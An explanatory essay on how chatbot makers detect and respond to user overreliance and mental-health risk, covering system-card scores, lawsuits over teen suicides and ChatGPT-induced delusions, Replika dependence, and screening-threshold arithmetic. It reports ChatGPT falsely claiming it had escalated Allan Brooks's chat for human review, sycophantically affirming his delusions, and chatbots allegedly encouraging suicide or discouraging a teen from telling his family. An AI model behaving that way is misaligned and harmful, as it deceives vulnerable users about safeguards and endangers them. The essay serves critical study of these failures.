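The choice of comparison also matters. GPT-5.5 broke the emotional reliance policy in 1.9% of replies in the April card and 8.5% in the July card, while the scores of three older models are identical in both. OpenAI explains that comparison figures come from recent versions of earlier models, so GPT-5.5 may have changed after its release. GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.7% was a clear improvement on the July figure but would have looked like a step backward from the April one. A rule that each model must be about as safe as the last one can permit a slow decline, and it would not have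 helped in April 2025 if the last one was GG.

The tests may be more useful for finding problems to fix. According to the August card, the original GPT-5.5 Instant broke the self-harm policy in 16.1% of replies, and updates in May and June reduced this to 3.3%. The rate for emotional reliance fell from 3.5% to 1.1%. Until these updates, people were using the weaker version.

The system cards show that a worse wellbeing score doesn't automatically block a release, even when the decline is statistically significant. Their wellbeing sections give no minimum score, so outsiders can't tell how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. A wellbeing test may still have stopped one, because companies publish system cards for the models they release, and a version that failed and went back for more training might leave no public trace.

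OpenAI does use firmer rules elsewhere. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which are run before its own staff can use a model widely as a coding agent. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three wellbeing tests, so we can't tell from its release what OpenAI would have done if the scores had fallen.

A strict pass mark would only be as good as the test behind it. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that OpenAI's tests measure only whether the model violated policy. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have focused on emergencies, and offers a broader benchmark that includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. That is closer to what Ruth talks about, but it still grades the chatbot's replies rather than what happens to her.

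Outside tests have a similar emphasis. In August 2026, the research organization Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Newer models responded much better than older ones to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. The results allow comparisons between companies, which OpenAI's own system cards do not. But the models were already public, so the findings could stop only future releases.

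## What went wrong in companion apps and similar chatbots?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days because users complained in public. Harm to one person in a private chat draws much less attention, and in the best-documented cases companies noticed it late or not at all. Some weren't looking for it, and others apparently had software that could detect it but took no effective action. The people behind Replika could see that users had become dependent, but disagreed about whether that was a problem. Several companies caused further harm when they changed or shut down a chatbot that people had grown attached to.

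Much of the detail comes from lawsuits, and no court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths or breakdowns described below.

### Companies that weren't looking

In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they did not search for suicidal or deluded users. The team running ChatGPT took return visits as a sign that the product was useful. ChatGPT told one accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a user who returned every day to discuss that claim would have looked satisfied in the usage figures.

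The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI had the transcripts all along, but it learned about the problem partly from users' emails to its executives.

Character.AI faced a similar accusation earlier. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports her allegation that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life, and also reports that he had sexualized conversations with it.

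Sewell's family and Character.AI each had only some of the signs of harm. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell became withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His family could see those changes but not his chats, which Character.AI had. Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) summarizes court filings in which Garcia's lawyers said the company had few, if any, ways to protect him or tell an adult how often he was chatting and about what. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described chatbot memory as capturing "a psychiatric profile of our kids". If that is even roughly right, the company was storing the information it needed and using it only to improve the conversation.

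Monitoring was harder for Character.AI than for most chatbot companies because its users write fiction with invented characters, and a line about wanting to die may be part of a story. But a company can ask a 14-year-old whether he means it, and if he doesn't, asking would only interrupt the story.

The courts never tested Garcia's account at trial. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive it. That ruling decided only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

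In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle the lawsuit. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case. Court documents show that the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Character.AI has also barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Because there was no trial, the public may never learn what Character.AI's systems recorded about Sewell before he died.

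### Flags that led to nothing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. He later talked to it about suicide and killed himself in April 2025. In their *Complaint*, his parents accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product, failing to warn users, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and let them continue because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

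According to the complaint, the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly count allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. These are the plaintiffs' figures, and no court has examined them.

If they are accurate, the pattern was much stronger evidence than any one message. The flags weren't independent, since one mistake, such as reading a short story as a confession, could have produced all of them. But someone who read an afternoon's worth of the chats could probably have told the difference. The failure would then lie in what OpenAI did with the flags. A system that scores each message but doesn't keep the scores can't detect that a boy is getting worse over time.

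OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. That history is relevant to what caused his death, but it doesn't excuse a weak response, because a user with that history needs more care.

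The 100 referrals are an ambiguous defense. A test that grades replies one at a time would count each as a success, but someone who is still talking about suicide after hearing the same advice 100 times is evidently not getting help. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot also discouraged Adam from telling his family, which would undo much of the good of suggesting a hotline. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though this was not an admission about Adam's death.

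Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that most safety tests would miss such a decline. The tests typically grade the last message of an exchange lasting a few turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In 2023, Microsoft found that its Bing chatbot was more likely to drift from its intended tone in long sessions, and temporarily capped their length. OpenAI has since tested conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable answers about suicide and self-harm less often as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable.

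Getting a person involved looks like a better response to the flags than blocking the conversations would have been. The suit points out that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could therefore have ended the chats, but that doesn't mean ending them would have been safe. Morrin and colleagues note that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends early or against their wishes, and that a dropped crisis-line call can interrupt the caller's recovery. They add that none of this proves any particular chatbot rule harmful.

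Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, is the clearest example of a user raising the alarm himself. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT had him convinced that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world depended on him. His conversations ran to more than a million words, so his engagement was exceptionally high.

With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT for its research on emotional use, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

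These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for ordinary chats, since ChatGPT was agreeable with nearly everyone that spring. Adler's results show that OpenAI had suitable tools, which it had published in March, two months before the episode. But he ran the classifiers afterwards, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI had flagged Brooks's chats at the time.

OpenAI did get a warning from Brooks at the time. When he realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation, and a few hours later said the chat had been marked for human review as a high-severity incident. It had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether anything has been flagged. A false assurance may be worse than a refusal, because a frightened user who believes it has less reason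 to look for help elsewhere.

Brooks was skeptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team, reporting a severe psychological impact. The team told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he objected, the team replied that chatbots can be wrong and encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad answers, a signal poorly suited to describing the psychological harm he had already reported in detail. Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI because it gets an enormous volume of messages and most of its support staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. Those are good reasons to have a separate route for such reports.

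Brooks and the Raines are both suing in San Francisco, where the Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) placed twelve suits against OpenAI under joint management in February, over the Raines' objection. The cases are still at an early stage. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

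The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 suits by December 1. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

One of the newest suits concerns a death that came after OpenAI started searching for conversations about suicide and offering alerts to parents. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, used ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, and his family saw nothing to worry about. The suit alleges that he asked the chatbot in March 2026 whether he should kill himself, and that in April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

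His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A classifier that scored mood by vocabulary might have rated those sessions as unusually happy.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What the company has said or done | What a court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
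| Garcia | A Character.AI chatbot encouraged Sewell Setzer to kill himself | Settled; barred under-18s from open-ended chat | Most claims could proceed; dismissed after the settlement |
| Raine | OpenAI's systems detected the danger and let the chats continue | Denies causing the death; admits that safeguards can degrade in long chats | Nothing yet on the merits |
| Brooks | ChatGPT is defective and caused psychological harm | Confirmed that ChatGPT can't escalate a chat for review | Nothing yet on the merits |
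| Habib | ChatGPT romanticized death and did not end the chat or alert anyone | Argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service | Nothing yet on the merits |

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company intended to make users dependent, though these claims are also untested.

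### Dependence that people knew about

OpenAI had encountered emotional dependence five years earlier, when it supplied a language model to the companion app Replika. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. Use grew rapidly during the pandemic, and the product was doing well by ordinary commercial standards. Replika then began charging for erotic messages. Adler, who was at OpenAI at the time, recalled distraught users writing on public forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

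Such a post is evidence of both benefit and harm. If a companion really was keeping someone's suicidal thoughts in check, it was helping them a great deal, and a price rise could end that help.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some of her colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger has since said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

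The argument from adult freedom is reasonable up to a point. A man may prefer a chatbot girlfriend to an evening at the pub, and an OpenAI employee is poorly placed to tell him he's wrong. The argument is much weaker for what Krueger found, because nobody signs up for a companion to get advice on starving themselves. The split addressed OpenAI's involvement more than the users' problem, since Replika carried on with other models and people still depended on it. OpenAI did not study its own users' emotional attachment until 2024, when its flirtatious new voice mode prompted the research with MIT.

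Users' emotional dependence on Replika was visible in their forum posts. Laestadius and colleagues (2022), in *Too Human and Not Human Enough*, analyzed 582 posts about mental health that Replika users made on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. They found reports of real support, and also of harm from emotional dependence. Unlike people addicted to a game, these users often felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions and that they had to look after it.

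Users may therefore return out of duty. Suppose Ruth opens her app at ten because she worries that the chatbot will be lonely. She would still look like a loyal user in the log, but she might feel guilty about spending an evening with her friends. A company could ask users directly whether they feel this way, and it could stop its chatbot from saying that it misses them.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. About 30 of them (3%) credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts. The students were lonelier than is typical, but they also felt they had a good deal of social support.

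That finding is weaker than it sounds because the survey had no comparison group, so some of the 30 might have recovered anyway or turned to a friend. It also left out people who had tried Replika and given up on it, perhaps because it upset them. But the finding is still important, since the students volunteered the information and people have some insight into what stopped them. If even a third of them were right, the app helped ten students greatly.

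The two studies are compatible. The Reddit posts show that dependence on Replika could hurt people, and the survey suggests that Replika could also help people in serious danger. Some people may have been both hurt and helped. Neither study measures how often either happened across the app's users. Only Replika's makers could have found out, by following a random sample of new users for a year and asking about their friends and state of mind as well as the app. Without such a study, both tolerating dependence and concluding that the app did more harm than good were guesses.

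### Corrections that hurt

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, Replika's companions stopped taking part in erotic roleplay worldwide. Some users had complained of unwanted sexual advances, so there was a case for a change. But people who thought of the companion as a partner found that it suddenly rejected them. Some were so distressed that moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services.

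In March, Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt people, and the company restored the old behavior for anyone who had joined before February. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 over data protection and age checks. The decision didn't settle whether the app or the change had harmed anyone's mental health.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* studied how users reacted. After the update, many felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this way were more likely to mourn the old one and to think less of the new version. In further surveys, users of AI companions said they felt closer to the companion than to their best human friend, and would mourn its loss more than that of other products they owned. People don't reliably predict how they will feel, but the reaction on the forums suggests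 that these users weren't exaggerating much.

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down at the end of September 2023. Banks surveyed several dozen of its users around that time for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to intense grief, and some compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Others tried to rebuild the same companion on another app. The study shows how a complete withdrawal can affect users and how much the effects vary, although Soulmate wasn't closed to protect them.

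OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model without notice. After an outcry, the company brought it back for paying users within days. In October, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. ChatGPT users can now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky".

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. For a product with 800 million weekly users, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

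Lai (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign by people who objected to the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. Some had built the model into their work, while others had lost what they considered a companion. Taking away users' choice without warning seems to have turned private disappointment into public protest. People can also complain about losing ordinary work software, so a company shouldn't count every protest as evidence of emotional dependence.

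A monitor can conclude from the grief that people were attached to the chatbot and that losing it hurt them, but can't tell whether they had been better off with it, since people also grieve for partners who were bad for them. A user's post that she has lost her only friend may be both a good reason to restore the model and a sign that the company should never have let her become so dependent on it.

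The studies also covered people only soon after the loss. A follow-up six months later could have shown whether they saw more of their friends, stayed miserable or moved to a less careful app. The volunteers who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, but a man who considers his Replika his wife might not respond the same way.

Timing makes these decisions harder. When a company takes a feature or model away, users feel the pain within hours and complain loudly, while any benefit builds slowly and few people will write in to say thanks. A company that responds only to the outcry will tend to reverse good corrections along with bad ones. But the pain is real, and much of it came from how the companies made the change. Replika and OpenAI (the first time) gave people no warning. Telling users in advance and letting them say goodbye would have taken little effort, and the companies could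 have done both without keeping an unsafe model running.

### What the cases share and how common they are

In nearly all these cases, the strongest sign of benefit came from the same behavior as the harm. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for a month because it kept telling him he was special, and Replika's most devoted users were the ones a change to the app could hurt most. So nobody should ever have taken more engagement as a sign that these users were doing well.

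The warnings also tended to arrive in places nobody had set up to receive them, such as executives' inboxes, a support desk and Reddit. The company usually had the chats, while the family could see the user withdrawing from other people. Some people show neither troubling chats nor visible withdrawal. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, point out that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

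The cases can't show how often any of this happens, because reporters and lawyers choose them when something went badly wrong and a transcript survived. One study of chatbot-related psychosis, described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), drew its 17 cases from news articles. News articles are a sensible source for learning what such episodes look like, and the researchers noticed that several began with ordinary practical use. But they could have found 17 cases this way whether the true number was 50 or 50,000.

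A list of deaths can't establish cause either. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 had died at that rate, there would have been roughly 72,000 suicides among them in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, it would prevent about as many. Thirty-three lawsuits are compatible with either. (An individual transcript can still be strong evidence about an individual death, which is what the courts will have to decide.)

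Selection can also hide good outcomes, because a person whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue and is unlikely to appear in the news. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* complains that people often bring up the suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged and never mention the Replika survey. The complaint is fair, but the survey's 30 self-reports came from people who chose to keep using the app, so they are a selected sample too.

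The companies' own figures at least have a denominator, but the companies decide what to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are handling mental health impacts well. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range is far above OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, but most people prone to delusions won't show signs of delusion to a chatbot in a given week.

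To get better numbers, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected chatbot-related episodes and patients donate their transcripts with consent. Researchers would then link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. Patients who reach a clinic are also a selected group, so the researchers would need comparable records for chatbot users who stayed well. Until someone collects this data, the cases are useful for understanding how monitoring fails, but they are a very poor guide to how many of a company's users are in Brooks's position.

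## Where should the threshold for acting be set?

When a classifier flags a user as emotionally overreliant, whether the chatbot company should respond depends on how likely the flag is to be right, and on how much good or harm the response would do if the flag is right or wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they screen large numbers of mostly healthy people for a rare disease. Chatbot companies can easily use the same arithmetic, but much of the evidence behind doctors' decisions doesn't apply to chatbots.

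### Most flags for a rare problem are wrong

Doctors look at both a test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it finds) and its specificity (the share of unaffected people it correctly does not flag). Ruth's company mostly needs the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct), which depends on how common the problem is as well as on the test.

A hypothetical chatbot has one million users, of whom 0.15% are truly overreliant (a rate borrowed from OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment). That makes 1,500 overreliant users and 998,500 others. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%.

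| | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Affected users missed | 150 | 150 |
| Unaffected users flagged | 9,985 | about 999 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.9% | 57% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, false flags outnumber true ones by more than seven to one because so many users are unaffected. A manager told that the classifier was "99% accurate" would probably assume that Ruth was in trouble, when the chance is about one in eight.

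OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test were right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, screening 10,000 people would find about one true case and raise about 100 false alarms.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about the 0.15% estimate itself. A classifier with a specificity of 99.85% would flag about 0.15% of users even if none were attached to the chatbot. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but it published no error rates with the estimate.

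### How sure does the company need to be?

Let $p$ be the probability that Ruth is overreliant, $B$ the benefit of responding if she is, and $C$ the harm of responding if she isn't. On average, responding does more good than harm if

$$pB>(1-p)C, \quad\text{which means}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+B}.$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Pauker and Kassirer introduced this approach to doctors in a 1980 paper on clinical decisions.

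For a gentle reminder to take a break, suppose that $B$ is 20 times $C$. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8%. For alerting a relative, suppose that $B$ is only twice $C$, which gives a threshold of 1/3, or 33%. The 11.9% flag therefore justifies the reminder but not the alert. (Both ratios are invented, and a company would have to argue for its own.)

A company that uses the first ratio will accept up to 20 unneeded reminders for each warranted one, and this classifier produces only about 7.4. That is far too many under the second ratio, which allows at most two unneeded alerts for each warranted one.

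The threshold for alerting a relative is high partly because a mistake can be serious. P11, who told her chatbot about a stepfather who violated family boundaries, might have been in real trouble if a company had contacted her household. Even a correct alert may not help much, since a worried mother could take away the phone.

The benefit also depends on how well the response works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented two in ten, the threshold would fall to 5%. If reminders turned out to do a quarter of the good the company had hoped for, $B$ would be five times $C$ and the threshold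 would rise to 16.7%, so Ruth's flag would no longer justify even a reminder.

The 11.9% figure is an average over everyone the classifier flags. If the classifier gives each user a score, flagged users with the lowest scores are less likely to be affected than those with the highest, so the company should compare each user's own probability with the threshold.

The other is that a score may not be a probability. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave patients ranked in the same order, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and might skip a biopsy. The Raines' complaint mentions messages that OpenAI's system flagged with more than 90% confidence. To interpret that figure, someone would have to check how many such messages actually came from people at risk.

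Reasonable people will also disagree about $B$ and $C$. In Vickers and colleagues' main example, a doctor who recommends a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer treats missing such a cancer as nine times worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with school-age children might want the biopsy at a lower risk than an older man who dreads the procedure. A chatbot company could allow for such differences by letting users choose how readily it checks on them, at least for mild responses.

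### Comparing flags with doing nothing

The threshold tells the company when to respond to one person. To judge whether a classifier is worth using across all its users, it can calculate what Vickers and colleagues call net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit}=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi-(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)\times w$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people affected, and $w$ is the odds at the action threshold, which equals $C/B$. Each true flag adds one point, and each false flag subtracts $w$ points, which is 1/20 for reminders and 1/2 for alerts to relatives.

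The table gives the total for the illustrative chatbot, which is the result multiplied by a million. A score of 851 is as good as correctly flagging 851 affected users with no false alarms.

| Who gets the response | Reminder | Alert to a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | −48,425 | −497,750 |
| Users flagged at 99% specificity | +851 | −3,643 |
| Users flagged at 99.9% specificity | +1,300 | +851 |

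The less specific classifier is useful for reminders, but if the company used it to alert relatives, it would do more harm than having no classifier at all. The more specific one is good enough for both. (The two scores of 851 aren't worth the same, because a warranted alert and a warranted reminder do different amounts of good.)

The last row is optimistic, though, because raising the cut-off on the company's existing classifier would usually lose true cases along with false ones. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the net benefit of reminders would be about 850, almost the same as with the looser cut-off, while the net benefit of alerts would still be about 401. The company might therefore run the same classifier with different cut-offs for different responses.

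It is reasonable to compare using a classifier with acting on everybody, because ChatGPT already shows break reminders in long sessions without first working out who is overreliant. With these figures, a reminder would be worth sending to all users if $B$ were more than about 670 times $C$. That is possible for a small notice that people can dismiss in a second, but much less likely for one that interrupts a difficult conversation.

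Vickers and colleagues warn against using these calculations to choose the threshold. The company should first decide which thresholds are reasonable by comparing the harm of missing someone with the harm of an unneeded response, then check whether the classifier helps. Otherwise it could pick whatever threshold made its classifier look good.

### What a depression questionnaire can teach

The PHQ-9, a questionnaire that doctors widely use to screen for depression, asks how often nine symptoms have bothered the patient over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and the usual cut-off is 10. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and Sun, 2021) combined data from 44,503 people. Measured against diagnostic interviews designed for clinicians, the questionnaire had a sensitivity and specificity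 of 85% at that cut-off.

In a group where 10% of people are depressed, about 39% of positive results would be right, which is good enough to decide who should talk to a doctor. But if a chatbot classifier had the same accuracy and looked for a problem affecting 0.15% of users, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. A test that clinicians find useful with their patients may not be useful on a company's whole user base.

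A cut-off of 10 maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, a common criterion for choosing cut-offs. This criterion gives equal weight to a percentage point of each, but when a problem is rare, a point of specificity affects far more people. In the illustrative example, raising sensitivity by one point finds 15 more affected users, while lowering specificity by one point flags 9,985 more unaffected users.

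Small samples also make cut-offs unreliable. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew random samples from the same pool of data and found the cut-off that performed best in each. It ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people, and still ranged from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000. The 100-person samples also overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, because the researchers chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same people.

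A chatbot company could easily repeat this mistake. If it labels 1,000 random users and 0.15% are overreliant, it will have only one or two true cases for choosing a cut-off. It would do better to collect many more cases deliberately, choose the cut-off on some of them and test it on the rest. It would then need to recalculate the positive predictive value for ordinary users, because true cases would be far more common in its sample than among them.

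The ninth question of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024) followed 130,028 adolescents who had answered it at outpatient visits. Of those who reported such thoughts nearly every day, 4.8% had a documented suicide attempt within a year. That answer had a specificity of 99.6%, so this is another very specific test whose positive predictions are mostly wrong.

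That 4.8% is still far above the 0.4% for the whole group. It is too low to treat a teenager who thinks about death nearly every day as certain to attempt suicide, but she needs someone to talk to her whether or not she ever would.

More worrying, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide had reported no such thoughts on that question. *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk* found a similar pattern in adults. Of 727 hospital patients, 116 screened positive for suicide risk on more specific questionnaires, and 73 of those 116 had not reported such thoughts on the PHQ-9 question. Some people may not have had the thoughts that day, and others may have preferred not to admit them. A company therefore shouldn't take a user's silence about suicide, or a reassuring answer in a pop-up, as proof that the user is safe.

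### A second test can rescue a weak first one

Doctors rarely treat someone based on one screening result. They follow it with a more careful test, which is practical because the screening has already ruled out most people.

*Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk With the Patient Health Questionnaire* (2015) reports that 24% of 1,416 psychiatric outpatients in Ohio gave a positive answer to the ninth PHQ-9 question. Only 6.0% screened positive on the Columbia scale, which has more detailed questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior, and clinicians judged only 1.4% to be at risk. The Columbia scale identified 19 of the 20 people the clinicians judged at risk, so it avoided many apparent false alarms while missing only one person. With only 20 cases, though, its true sensitivity could be quite a bit lower.

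*A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* also found a gap between the two questionnaires, in 2,677 patients with mood disorders. Only 27.5% of those who answered the PHQ-9 question positively were also positive on the Columbia scale. The PHQ-9 question missed about a quarter of the people whom the Columbia scale identified, and a second test given only to those who screen positive on the first would miss them too.

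Suppose the illustrative company gives a second test, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to all 11,335 users flagged at 99% specificity. The second test would still flag 1,215 of the affected users and about 499 of the unaffected ones. The positive predictive value would rise from 11.9% to 71%, well above the threshold for alerting a relative, but the company would miss 285 affected users instead of 150.

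This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A second language model reading the same chat may well mistake the same short story for a confession. Asking Ruth how often she saw her friends this month would provide new information, and so would having a trained person talk to her. The company would need enough trained people to do this. The Ohio researchers considered the Columbia scale useful provided that adequate, immediate clinical follow-up was available, which it isn't if a company's reviewers can't keep up with their queue.

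### Predicting suicide is harder than noticing distress

Research on hospital records suggests that a chatbot company may struggle to predict who will attempt suicide, even though it has far more data about its users than a doctor gets from nine questions. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms had high specificities of 91% to 95%, but only 6% to 17% of the people they classed as high risk later needed hospital treatment for self-harm or died by suicide. The researchers concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets help.

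They also calculated how often a typical algorithm's high-risk labels would be right in different populations. They assumed that the label was ten times as common among people who went on to have the predicted outcome as among those who didn't. Among patients leaving hospital after self-harm, 16% of whom would harm themselves again within a year, 66% of the labels would be right. For suicide in the general population, which has a yearly rate of 0.01%, only 0.1% of the labels would be right.

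The classifier in the illustrative chatbot flags affected users 90 times as often as unaffected ones, which is generous. With the same factor of ten instead, only about 1.5% of its flags would be right, too few to justify even a gentle reminder. A chatbot classifier could well beat that factor, because recognizing a problem that someone is already describing should be easier than predicting an event months away. But its makers would have to demonstrate this on ordinary users.

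Clinical guidance in England reflects the poor record. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that NICE, which advises the National Health Service, said in its 2022 self-harm guideline that staff should not use risk tools to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. They should focus instead on what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE based this advice on a review of only two studies, neither of which tested whether using a tool changed patients' outcomes. NICE worried that hospitals would turn away people with low scores. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that this could happen but point out that nobody has shown it happens more often with tools than without them. Fazel helped develop some of these tools, but the criticism of the evidence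 seems fair.

Even so, the objection is little reason for a chatbot company to act on suicide predictions now. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also oppose introducing tools before anyone has tested them on new patients and measured their effects. Until then, the company can respond to what people tell it. If a user says he wants to die, it should offer help without first estimating his chance of an attempt, and it should never withhold that help because of a low score.

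### When several weeks of signs beat one message

Ruth once typed that she couldn't face an evening without the chatbot. Suppose such remarks are ten times as common among overreliant users as among others. One remark from a random user would then raise the probability of overreliance from 0.15% to about 1.5%. A second remark on another night, if equally informative, would raise it to 13%, and a third to 60%. Several such remarks could therefore justify quite a serious response, even if one alone is too weak to justify any.

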